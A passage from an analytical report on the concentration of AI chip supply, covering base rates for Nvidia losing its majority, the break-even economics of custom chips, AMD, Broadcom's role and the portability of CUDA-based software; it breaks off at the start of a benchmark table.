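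### Factories, memory and lithography

Manufacturing, by contrast, became more concentrated. In the early 2000s more than twenty companies could make logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) with the most advanced process of the day. AMD gave up its factories in 2009 and IBM in 2015. GlobalFoundries took over both companies' factories, then stopped work on its own 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

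About twenty firms made DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in the mid-1990s. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, and Micron bought Elpida the next year. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, have made most of the world's DRAM ever since.

Nikon and Canon of Japan sold most lithography machines around 1990. ASML, founded in 1984, overtook Nikon in sales in the early 2000s and later became the only firm to sell EUV machines. Nikon and Canon still sell machines for less demanding work.

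### Why factories concentrate

A leading-edge factory cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs around $20 billion now. The owner pays most of that before selling any chips. Spread over five years, $20 billion is $4 billion a year, so a company that processes 500,000 wafers a year has to recover $8,000 on each. A company with half the volume has to recover $16,000 per wafer while selling at the same market price.

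The number of firms that can survive depends on how this fixed cost compares with the industry's profits. If an industry earns $60 billion in gross profit over one generation of technology, and each firm must spend $10 billion to take part, at most six firms can recover their spending. If the cost doubles with each generation while profit grows by 40 percent, that limit falls to four firms in the next generation and two in the one after.

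The busiest factory also usually improves fastest, because engineers find the causes of defects by processing wafers. If the cost per chip falls by 20 percent every time a firm's total output doubles, a firm that has made four times as many chips as its rival makes each one for 36 percent less. A newcomer has to sell at a loss until it catches up, while the leader's costs keep falling.

Chip designers can avoid much of the expense of building a factory by paying a foundry to make their chips. AMD's second challenge to Intel relied on TSMC, whose manufacturing process had moved ahead of Intel's. Amazon put its own processors into its data centres without building a factory. Concentration among foundries therefore made it easier to enter chip design, and the same could happen with AI chips.

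Large customers also matter, because they dislike depending on one supplier and sometimes pay to create another. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer, it wanted a second source, and in 1982 Intel agreed to license its designs to AMD. AMD, which is now taking server business from Intel, got its place in the market partly through that demand. The Next Platform credits the later success of Opteron, AMD's server chip, to the first hyperscalers, which needed more computing per dollar than normal progress in chips would give them.

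With EUV lithography, chipmakers supported a single supplier instead of seeking a second. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 percent of ASML and put about €1.4 billion into its research. A second supplier would have given them more bargaining power, but the technology was so expensive that they paid to make sure they had one at all.

### Where the pattern fails

These cases suggest that design leaders lose ground within a decade or two, while layers that need a lot of capital become more concentrated. The second pattern is stronger, but it applies only to the number of firms, and the leaders can still change. TSMC overtook Intel in process technology in the late 2010s. South Korean firms displaced the Japanese firms that led memory in the 1980s, and Nikon and Canon took the lead in lithography from American companies. A layer could therefore stay just as concentrated but come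 under the control of firms in another country.

Some dominant suppliers have kept their lead for decades. Intel's share of x86 processors for PCs and servers fell below 70 percent in 2026 for the first time since 1995, according to CRN. IBM never lost its majority of mainframes. AMD had taken a quarter of the server market from Intel by 2006 but later lost all of it, so a forecast that extrapolated from AMD's gains in 2006 would have been wrong. Intel and IBM lasted partly because customers had programs that ran only on x86 or IBM-compatible machines.

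### The yearly chance of losing a majority

The simplest base rate is the number of lost majorities divided by the number of years in which leaders could have lost one. Three leaders had 67 such years in total: IBM from about 1960 to 1990, Intel in servers from 2004 to 2026, and Nvidia in graphics cards from 2011 to 2026. There were two losses if IBM lost business computing around 1990, even though it kept mainframes, and if Intel has now lost servers once Arm chips are included. The yearly chance of a loss is then 2/67, or 3.0 percent.

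To compound it, take the chance of keeping the majority in one year and multiply it by itself ten times:

1 − (1 − 0.030)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

That is a 26 percent chance of losing the majority within ten years. The answer changes a good deal with the choice of cases:

| Cases | Years | Losses | Yearly chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaders, but Intel still has its majority | 67 | 1 | 1.5% | 14% |
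| Three leaders plus Intel in all x86 chips | 98 | 2 | 2.0% | 19% |
| Three leaders | 67 | 2 | 3.0% | 26% |
| Three leaders plus 3dfx | 70 | 3 | 4.3% | 35% |

3dfx dominated 3D graphics cards for games for about three years in the late 1990s, then sold its assets to Nvidia in 2000. Few people would think to include it on a list of dominant chip suppliers. Such lists favor firms that lasted, so they make dominance look more durable than it was. There may be a smaller bias the other way, because the fall of a giant like IBM attracts more study than a firm's continued dominance.

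Two losses are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If losses occur at random at a constant rate, two in 67 years are consistent with a yearly chance of 0.5 to 9.4 percent (a 90 percent interval), or 5 to 63 percent over ten years. Even this range assumes that the cases are independent, and three of the four rows count Intel's server majority as lost, though it is still uncertain whether it has been.

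Another weakness of the count, which is easier to correct, is that it treats a leader with 99 percent of the market as no safer than one with 55 percent. Nvidia starts at about 65 percent, so losing 15 points would bring it down to half. Intel's share of x86 server chips fell by 34.5 points in the nine years after 2017, or 3.8 points a year. At that rate, Nvidia would drop below half in about four years. IBM lost about ten points over some fifteen years, and at that rate Nvidia would take more than twenty years. A yearly chance of about 5 percent that Nvidia drops below half, somewhat above the simple count, seems a reasonable starting estimate, although choosing 5 over 4 or 7 is a judgement.

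| Yearly chance | Majority lost by 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| **5%** | **10%** | **23%** | **40%** |
| 8% | 15% | 34% | 57% |

Supply is slightly more likely to count as concentrated under the forecast question than under this table's measure, because a leader can regain its majority or another firm can win one.

### What is different about AI chips

The market for AI chips is growing far faster than older chip markets did. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.13 million server processors in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent in a year, while sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, Nvidia's share would fall from 65 to 26 percent in a year if it delivered only as much computing power as it had the year before. A leader that can't get enough wafers or memory can therefore lose its majority much faster than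 IBM or Intel could. Growth could also make chip manufacturing less concentrated. In the earlier example, if profits tripled while the cost of a new generation doubled, the industry would have room for nine firms instead of six, at least until growth slowed.

Nvidia's customers are also unusually rich. IBM was for a time the most valuable company in the world, and hardly any of its customers could have paid for a rival line of mainframes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, according to The Chip Letter, more than three times what Nvidia earned from AI computing in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Google already has its own chips and can afford to keep funding them through a few bad generations. Customers' wealth is probably the best reason to put the yearly chance of Nvidia losing its dominance above the rate implied by the historical count.

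Governments have intervened before. The US Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case only in 1982, so IBM's record doesn't reliably show how long a leader lasts without intervention. The Shape of Code points out that most papers on the mainframe market don't mention the lawsuit. Intervention now goes further. Export controls reserve much of the Chinese market for Huawei and other local designers, which lowers Nvidia's worldwide share but has less effect on its share outside China. Subsidies for domestic factories, and the US government's purchase of about a tenth of Intel in 2025, may keep manufacturers in business that would otherwise have dropped out.

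The base rate applies directly only to the majority question, but it also sets a limit for the HHI question. A firm with half the market alone adds 2,500 points to the HHI, so the index cannot fall below 2,500 while any firm holds a majority. It can stay above that level long after the majority is gone. For example, a market split 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent has an HHI of 2,850. The chance that the HHI drops below 2,500 by 2036 must therefore be lower than the chance that no designer has a majority. The 90 percent count has no such link to a majority.

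## Judging the threat from custom chips and from AMD

Nvidia's largest customers are the companies best placed to stop buying from it. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to CIO Dive. If they pay about as much per unit of computing power as everyone else, their purchases make up roughly 33 points of Nvidia's 60 percent share of new computing power. Nvidia's share would fall to half if hyperscalers replaced 30 percent of those purchases with their own chips.

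Google and Amazon have shown that a cloud company can design AI chips and install them in large numbers. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have announced far more than they are known to have delivered. AMD matters mostly to the other buyers, few of which could afford to design a chip.

### How a company gets its own chip

A custom chip usually takes two to three years to go from first plans to filling data centres, so the company has to start by guessing what AI models will need by then. Its architects choose the kinds of arithmetic the chip will do, how much memory it will have and how fast it will exchange data with other chips. Engineers turn those choices into detailed logic and simulate it to find mistakes. The design partner then does the physical design, placing billions of transistors and the wires between them, and orders the first wafers from the foundry. The wafers take several months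 to make. Engineers test the samples and sometimes have to correct the design and order again, while programmers adapt the company's models to the new chip. The company places its main order only after this work is done.

Companies differ in how much of the work on their custom chips they do themselves. Google has developed seven generations of TPU with Broadcom since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Amazon bought the chip design company Annapurna Labs in 2015 and does more of the work itself. Its partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from TPUs.

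A late chip has to compete with a newer Nvidia product than its designers had planned for. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 was about six months late because design changes requested by OpenAI made the simulations unstable and because members of the chip team left. A chip can also be designed for the wrong work. Microsoft reportedly designed its first AI chip, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and never ran production AI services on it at scale. Tesla spent years on a training chip called Dojo, then disbanded the team in August 2025, when Elon Musk decided that a later Tesla chip made Dojo redundant.

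A chip programme can also fail to attract outside users, which leaves one company to cover the whole cost through its own use of the chip. Intel, which sells to any buyer, had trouble attracting users to its Gaudi 3 accelerator. The software was immature, and Intel cut its 2024 shipment target by more than 30 percent.

Five of the American companies discussed here had built an AI chip for their own data centres by 2025: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. Of these, only Google and Amazon supply more than a few percent of the world's new computing power. This record is a good reason to discount the announcement of a company's first chip, although five is a small sample and Microsoft and Meta are still trying.

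### When making a chip beats buying one

Making a chip pays if the savings exceed the fixed cost of the programme, which covers engineers, design software, licensed circuits and test runs. The number of Nvidia chips that the company has to replace is:

break-even volume = fixed programme cost ÷ (Nvidia's price − cost of custom chips that do the same work)

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $33,000 to $42,000 as part of a system. It puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60 percent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65. If a design partner earned a 60 percent margin on an equally good chip with the same manufacturing cost, the customer would pay $6,400 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $16,000. That is $21,500 less than the midpoint of the B200's price range, so a custom chip programme with a fixed cost of $1 billion would break even after replacing about 47,000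 B200s.

Companies seldom disclose the fixed cost, so the table below uses two round figures, $1 billion and $5 billion. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which suggests these figures are the right order of magnitude, although the money presumably paid for finished chips as well as design work.

| Custom chip | Cost per B200 replaced | Saving | Break-even at $1 billion | Break-even at $5 billion |
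|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as a B200 | $16,000 | $21,500 | 47,000 | 233,000 |
| Three quarters as fast | $21,300 | $16,200 | 62,000 | 309,000 |
| Half as fast | $32,000 | $5,500 | 182,000 | 909,000 |
| As fast, but late: Nvidia has halved its price per unit of computing power | $16,000 | $2,750 | 364,000 | 1,818,000 |

Doubling the budget doubles the break-even volume, but halving the chip's speed nearly quadruples it, and arriving a generation late raises it almost eightfold. A chip less than 43 percent as fast as a B200 cannot break even at any volume. A six-month delay can therefore matter more than a large cost overrun.

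The calculation somewhat overstates the saving from custom chips, because Nvidia's system price includes other parts, such as a general-purpose processor for every two B200s. At $30,000, the lowest price Jensen Huang gave for a B200 alone, the saving falls to $14,000 and the first break-even volume rises to 71,000. The table also leaves out the electricity and floor space that extra, slower chips would need.

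Google is far past any of these thresholds. Its latest TPU, the v7, costs it about $12,000, by Epoch AI's estimate. It takes 1.08 of them to match a B200's peak speed, so about $13,000 of TPUs replaces a $37,500 chip, a saving of 65 percent. Google claims that its total cost per chip is about 44 percent lower than with an Nvidia system. A smaller saving makes sense, since buildings, electricity and networking cost money with either chip. The TPUs delivered in the last quarter of 2025 were equivalent to about 390,000 B200s, so at $24,500 each they saved Google almost $10 billion in three months. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, at about $9,000 less per H100-equivalent than Nvidia's, saved it around $8 billion on paper.

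Few other companies buy enough chips to justify designing their own. A company that needs 20,000 B200s can't recover the $1 billion cost of a chip programme, even if its own chip is just as good. As the market grows, more companies will buy enough to justify a programme, but programme costs will probably rise too, because each new manufacturing process makes design more expensive.

Nvidia could also lower its price. At $16,000 it would still earn a 60 percent gross margin on a chip that costs $6,400 to make, and the saving from using a custom chip would disappear. A general price cut would be very expensive for Nvidia while demand exceeds supply, because it would also go to buyers with no chip of their own. A large customer can therefore profit from a custom chip it hardly uses, if the threat of switching gets it a discount.

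### AI in chip design

AI tools may lower the fixed cost of designing a chip. Amazon used a group of AI agents to run hundreds of experiments on reducing the power use of its next chip, Trainium4. The agents cut the time needed for circuit optimisation from months to less than a week and made one important training circuit 30 percent more energy-efficient, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a report on Amazon's annual cloud conference.

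These are Amazon's own figures, and they cover only one step in the process. Trainium4's release has not moved earlier. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that it would come in late 2026 or early 2027, and Amazon now plans to release it in the second half of 2027. But Amazon raised its target for the chip's speed from six times Trainium3's to ten times, so it may have used some of the gain for a more ambitious design.

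If engineering makes up half of a $1 billion programme and AI halves the engineering cost, the fixed cost falls to $750 million and the break-even volume falls from 47,000 chips to 35,000. AI could have a larger effect by reducing the need for design partners. A customer that did the physical design itself, and paid $6,400 for each chip instead of $16,000, would save $31,100 on every B200 it replaced. Its fixed cost would rise, but the total saving grows with volume, so the biggest buyers have the most to gain. Nvidia and Broadcom can use similar tools, so the effect on market shares is hard to predict, but more companies should still be able to design a chip.

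### Deliveries and promises

The programmes look much closer in size when measured by announcements than by deliveries.

| Programme | Delivered or in use | Announced | Main users outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2 million H100-equivalents in Q3 2026 | Up to 1 million TPUs for Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Trainium | 1.4 million Trainium2 by early 2026; Trainium3 since December 2025 | 2 gigawatts for OpenAI; Trainium4 in late 2027 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
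| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200 since January 2026, volume undisclosed | Further use alongside Nvidia and AMD | OpenAI, whose models Microsoft runs on it |
| Meta MTIA | Hundreds of thousands of mostly weak chips | Four new generations by the end of 2027 | None |
| OpenAI with Broadcom | Volume undisclosed | 10 gigawatts, starting in late 2026 | None |
| AMD | 226,000 H100-equivalents in Q4 2025 | 6 gigawatts for OpenAI | Any buyer |

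Google's custom-chip programme is by far the largest. On paper, its TPU v7 is almost as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with a peak 8-bit rate of 4,614 trillion operations a second against about 5,000. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to TPUs. Anthropic's October 2025 order could add up to a million more TPUs, but the final number may be lower. Google and Meta were also discussing a multi-billion-dollar TPU deal in February 2026, but had not agreed one when Tom's Hardware reported the talks.

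Amazon's chip programme has depended heavily on one customer, Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. About 500,000 were running for Anthropic at one site in Indiana by October 2025. OpenAI's 2-gigawatt agreement would reduce that dependence. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon now also sells its chips, which makes it harder to distinguish custom chips from merchant chips.

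Amazon's earlier sixfold target for Trainium4 was for 4-bit arithmetic, and its 8-bit target at the time was only threefold. If the new tenfold target is also for 4-bit arithmetic, the chip will add much less to Amazon's total in H100-equivalents, which measure 8-bit speed, than the tenfold figure suggests.

Microsoft and Meta have working chips of their own, but their programmes are small. Microsoft's Maia 200 matches Blackwell's 8-bit speed on paper, and Microsoft says it delivers 30 percent more performance per dollar than the best hardware the company already had. Meta plans a new MTIA chip about every six months, and the MTIA 500, due in 2027, should have twice Blackwell's speed. Yet Microsoft still intends to buy from Nvidia and AMD, and Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy "millions of AI chips" from Nvidia. Meta uses its own chips to run finished models for Facebook and Instagram,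 and trains its largest models on Nvidia's chips.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom signed an agreement for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips, with the first deployment planned for the second half of 2026. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that much power would run 5 million chips. If each were as fast as a B200, together they would supply 12.5 million H100-equivalents, more than 60 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's sales database does not yet include an OpenAI chip.

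The same few customers also appear in several of these plans. OpenAI has agreements for Trainium, AMD and Broadcom chips, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Maia, and Nvidia has reserved data-centre capacity for OpenAI. Anthropic is the main outside user of both TPUs and Trainium. Adding up the announcements as if they were independent will overstate future supply, because if one company ran short of money, four or five of the plans could shrink at once. Nvidia's sales could shrink too, so market shares might change little even if total supply fell a lot.

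Tom's Hardware reports a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 percent of AI servers shipped in 2026, with custom-chip shipments growing 44.6 percent that year and merchant-chip shipments growing 16.1 percent. If both rates continued, custom chips would overtake merchant chips in about 2031. But this estimate counts servers instead of computing power, and it extrapolates from a single projected year. AMD's gains on Intel looked just as convincing in 2006 and later disappeared.

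### AMD as a second source

AMD supplied only about 5 percent of new computing power at the end of 2025, less than half its share a year earlier, but its orders imply a recovery. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several years, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as it meets certain targets. AMD is still in a weak position, since it had to offer its customer a stake in the company.

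AMD has also reserved about 11 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with roughly 60 percent for Nvidia and 15 percent for Broadcom. Packaging doesn't translate exactly into computing power, but 11 percent would leave room for AMD to double its share.

Smaller buyers are showing interest too. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD was starting to win over customers even before Huang left Nvidia, and gives the example of Cirrascale, a cloud company with 25 data centres. These buyers matter because custom chips threaten this part of Nvidia's business only if Google or Amazon sells to them.

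If AMD took ten points from Nvidia's 65 percent share, the HHI would fall from about 4,800 to 3,750, but the answers to the other two forecast questions would not change. Nvidia would still have a majority, and the 90 percent count would stay at three because AMD is already one of the large designers.

### How Nvidia defends its share

Nvidia now releases a new or improved product about once a year. It began shipping the B200 in late 2024, the B300 in mid-2025 and systems with Rubin chips in the second half of 2026. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Every new generation lowers the price a custom chip has to beat, as in the last row of the break-even table. A company that takes three years to design a chip therefore has to predict Nvidia's prices two or three products ahead.

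Nvidia also buys scarce capacity before its rivals can. By August 2026 it had committed $279 billion for supply and capacity, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Judging by its gross margin, the goods it sold that quarter cost about $24 billion, so the commitments could pay for nearly three years of production at that rate. A rival with a better chip still needs wafers, memory and packaging, and Nvidia has already reserved much of the supply. But if demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for capacity it didn't need.

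Nvidia reserves data centres as well as parts. SiliconANGLE reports that it has secured 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI at a SoftBank Energy site in Portsmouth. GfxSpeak describes credit support of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the Portsmouth site could go through several upgrades over 20 years. If Nvidia supplies those upgrades, it may keep OpenAI as a customer for many generations of chips.

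Nvidia also invests in the companies that buy its chips. The investor Tunguz puts its holdings in AI start-ups and specialist cloud companies at $101 billion. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's sales grew 13 percent to hyperscalers and 25 percent to everyone else, but the average time it waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. So Nvidia is coming to depend less on customers that design their own chips and more on those that need its help to pay. This should protect its market share while investors keep funding AI companies, but it could make a downturn worse.

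Demand still exceeds what Nvidia can deliver. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, with data-centre revenue up 110 percent in a year. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for the fiscal year that covers most of 2027, and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Nvidia raised the forecast in November.

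Whether 70 percent revenue growth is enough to keep Nvidia's share depends on its prices. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of an H100's worth of Nvidia computing power halved from about $31,000 to $15,000, a fall of roughly 30 percent a year. If prices kept falling at that rate, Nvidia would deliver 2.4 times as much computing power as the year before (1.7 ÷ 0.7). Total sales of computing power have been growing 2.5 times a year, so its share would hardly change. If its prices fell only 15 percent, Nvidia would deliver twice as much, and its share would drop from 60 to 48 percent if the market still grew 2.5 times. That would be hard for the other designers to achieve, because together they would have to deliver 3.25 times as much as the year before. It is conceivable, though, because rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that fiscal year.

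### Competition to run finished models

Custom chips have their best chance in inference, the running of trained models for users. A company can design a chip around a few models that it runs billions of times, while developers who train new models want hardware that can handle whatever they try next. Tom's Hardware cites a Deloitte projection that inference would account for two thirds of AI computing in 2026. The article also says custom chips save up to 65 percent in large-scale inference, though that figure is a best case.

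In December 2025 Nvidia moved to protect this business by licensing technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips produce answers very quickly, and hiring Groq's founder. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training further into inference. That is a trade journalist's judgement, not a measurement, but Nvidia's revenue is consistent with it. If inference takes two thirds of computing, Nvidia can't account for three fifths of new computing power without a large inference business.

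Amazon has responded with a faster inference chip of its own, the Trainium3SR, released in December 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon designed the chip together with an open model called Ergo, which can generate 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on it. Making both gives Amazon the advantage of tuning them together, but Ergo's speed is weak evidence of how well the chip would run another company's model.

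Nvidia also earns money from some custom systems. Amazon plans to let Trainium4 connect to Nvidia chips through Nvidia's link technology, NVLink Fusion. Nvidia could then keep part of a data centre's business even if it lost the main chip order.

### Huang's resignation

Custom chips and AMD threaten Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in different ways. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which can replace Nvidia purchases in their data centers and which they also rent to cloud customers. AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's directly, but buyers may have to adapt software written for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Growth in either could reduce Nvidia's share while leaving chip manufacturing concentrated, because Nvidia, AMD and many designers of custom chips rely on TSMC. A forecast should therefore track the market shares of chip designers separately from those of manufacturers.

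Analysts disagree about how much this matters. After the investment firm Bernstein halved its target for Nvidia's share price, one of its analysts said "Jensen is Nvidia" (Cameron, 2026, *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?*). The industry analyst Patience expects very little to change for customers in the short term, since Nvidia has planned its products years ahead. But he points out that Huang was also Nvidia's chief dealmaker and its main contact with Washington and Beijing. This distinction between products and relationships seems more useful, because the engineers can carry on with Rubin's successor, but Nvidia's defences now include hundreds of billions of dollars in negotiated commitments that Huang's personal relationships probably helped to secure.

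Customers have had only three weeks to react to Jensen Huang's resignation. The Information expects it to strengthen existing interest in AMD, and CBS News also sees an opportunity for competitors (*Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies*). Amazon has not pulled back, and on 1 December its cloud chief repeated a plan, first announced in August, to install 2 million more Nvidia chips over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If each chip is at least as fast as a B200, they would add at least 5 million H100-equivalents, more than five times the computing power of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had installed by early 2026.

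Amazon's order is good evidence that Nvidia's sales are safe through 2028, but weak evidence about later years. Buyers can't easily change contracts they signed before November, so any who have lost confidence in Nvidia would first show it in their orders for delivery in 2028 or later. The resignation should therefore affect a forecast for 2031 more than one for 2028, but only modestly unless the next chief executive makes poor product decisions.

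### More designers who share a supplier

Broadcom's customers include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Fujitsu of Japan and the Chinese company ByteDance. Marvell has worked with Amazon and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware estimates that Broadcom and Marvell together have about 95 percent of the market for helping other companies design AI chips. Several more companies could therefore start designing AI chips while relying on the same two American firms for help with most of them.

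Suppose the custom programmes do well and new computing power in some future year is split as follows. These figures are illustrative, chosen to show how the measures respond.

| Designer | Share by designer | Share with Broadcom's customers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 45% | 45% |
| Google | 22% | Broadcom: 31% |
| Meta | 5% | (in Broadcom's share) |
| OpenAI | 4% | (in Broadcom's share) |
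| Amazon | 9% | 9% |
| AMD | 8% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 4% | 4% |
| Huawei | 3% | 3% |
| **HHI** | **about 2,700** | **about 3,150** |
| **90 percent count** | **6** | **4** |

In this market no designer has a majority and it takes six designers to reach 90 percent, so two of the three forecast questions resolve as "no" and the HHI question resolves as "yes". But if Broadcom placed the factory orders for all three customers, as it does for Google, a government that could reach Broadcom would need to deal with four firms instead of six to cover 93 percent of computing power.

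Broadcom's plans suggest that its customers would need some time to take a much larger share of the market. In early 2026, it told investors that it saw a way to reach more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027. If custom accelerators again make up 65 percent of that, at about $5,000 per H100-equivalent, its customers would receive 13 million H100-equivalents. Total sales that year would be around 83 million if they kept growing 2.5 times a year, so Broadcom's customers would have about 16 percent, or 22 percent if prices fell by 30 percent. Google alone had about 22 percent in late 2026. Broadcom's customers would take a much larger share only if Broadcom exceeded its target or the market grew more slowly.

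Large customers also have a reason to rely less on Broadcom, since a 60 percent margin adds $9,600 to a chip that costs $6,400 to make. Google already uses a second partner, MediaTek of Taiwan, for the v7, and the trade press reported a possible agreement with Marvell in April 2026. If AI tools make physical design easier, some customers may place their own orders with TSMC. Broadcom is a less secure point of control than Nvidia because its biggest customers are rich and technically able, and might learn to do its work themselves.

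Those customers are also among the largest users of AI chips. When Google designs a TPU, orders it through Broadcom and installs it in its own data centre, Google is both the supplier and the user. A rule that applies only when a designer sells a chip to someone else would not cover that TPU.

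## Judging whether open software frees buyers from Nvidia

A buyer that replaces Nvidia's chips also has to replace some of the software that runs on them. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, includes a programming language, a compiler and large libraries of kernels. Kernels are small programs that each perform one operation of an AI model on one kind of chip. Programmers have been writing code for CUDA since 2007. If moving that code to other chips becomes cheap, AMD and Google can compete for buyers that can't afford to design their own chips.

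### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta. The models consist largely of matrix multiplications, which developers request in code that doesn't name a chip. PyTorch then calls a kernel for whichever chip holds the data. On an Nvidia chip the kernel usually comes from cuBLAS, a CUDA library, and on an AMD chip from AMD's equivalent, hipBLASLt. PyTorch's compiler can also generate kernels in Triton, an open language from OpenAI that works on both companies' chips.

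The kernel divides the result into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the chip's computing units. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 20 tiles on a chip with eight units. The chip needs three rounds, and half the units are idle in the last one, so a sixth of the capacity is wasted. A chip with ten units would finish the same tiles in two rounds with no units idle. Real kernels also have to suit the chip's memory and the size of its thread groups (32 threads on Nvidia's chips and 64 on AMD's MI350X). A kernel can therefore give correct results on a new chip but run slowly.

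A large model runs on many chips, which have to exchange results after each step. Nvidia's library for this is NCCL and AMD's is RCCL. Each is tuned to the links between its own company's chips.

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU | Portable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM, SGLang | Mostly, but newest on TPUs |
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch | JAX, and now PyTorch | Mostly |
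| Compiler | Triton | Triton | XLA | Between Nvidia and AMD, with retuning |
| Kernels | CUDA, cuBLAS | HIP, hipBLASLt | Pallas | Only by translating or rewriting |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | Google's own links, through XLA | No |

CUDA ties buyers to Nvidia through kernels and communication between chips. A company that uses only standard PyTorch operations may never write any CUDA code. The companies with the most to lose from switching away from Nvidia have written their own CUDA kernels or depend on a small library whose author tested it only on Nvidia's chips.

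### How far the alternatives have come

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Its HIP language is so similar to CUDA that AMD's tools can translate most CUDA code automatically. The open-source project ZLUDA attempts the harder task of running compiled CUDA programs on AMD chips without the source code, but large AI developers have the source code and can use HIP.

Translating a program preserves what it does, but not its speed. Zhang and colleagues found that when thousands of threads added to one shared counter, the MI350X could be more than ten times slower than Nvidia's B200, because its eight pieces have to coordinate every update. Their engineers rewrote one kernel that did this so that each block of threads first added up its own results, which cut the updates from about a million to a thousand and made the kernel more than four times faster.

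AMD's software has improved a lot. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis say they once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia in AI chips. They now see "a great chance", provided AMD can speed up production of its Helios racks and give its programmers enough stable machines for testing. They report more bugs to AMD than anyone else, so they know the failures firsthand, though they also help AMD fix them.

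The remaining faults are mostly in systems that spread one model over many machines. Operators of large models now often process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's version of each technique worked alone, but combinations often failed. One combination scored close to zero on a test of school mathematics, while a simpler set-up scored above 95 percent. AMD has fixed that fault, but in July 2026 another configuration still scored about 80 percent instead of 94 when handling 64 requests at once. A buyer might not notice such errors, because the answers still read well.

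Outside users of Google's TPUs long had to write in JAX, Google's preferred framework, and customers told Google that this made the chips harder to adopt, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Google responded with TorchTPU, which is meant to let developers run PyTorch models on TPUs by changing the device name to "tpu" and leaving the rest of the model code alone (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *TorchTPU*). It converts PyTorch's operations into a standard format, which Google's XLA compiler turns into a program for the chip. TorchTPU was still in private testing in early September, with an open-source release planned for October, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

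Some models would not run well on TPUs even with perfect software compatibility. The latest TPUs multiply matrices on a grid 256 cells wide. Some models, including OpenAI's open gpt-oss, divide their attention calculations into pieces 64 wide, which can fill at most a quarter of the grid. Nvidia's chips use smaller tiles, so they waste almost no capacity. A developer can avoid the waste on TPUs by choosing different dimensions before training, but a company that downloads a finished model can't change them.

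Serving software is probably the most useful alternative for small buyers. vLLM and SGLang, both open source, group users' requests and manage the chip's memory, so a company can run a downloaded model without writing kernels. Once someone has adapted them to a chip, every later user can reuse that work. SGLang already ran on TPUs through JAX in July, and LMSYS (2026) announced a PyTorch version for later in the year.

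### Benchmarks on several makers' chips

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, to measure how fast different chips serve the same model, and repeats the test as the software changes. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) used it for the first independent test of Google's TPU v7. The test ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

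| Measure | TPU v7 | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
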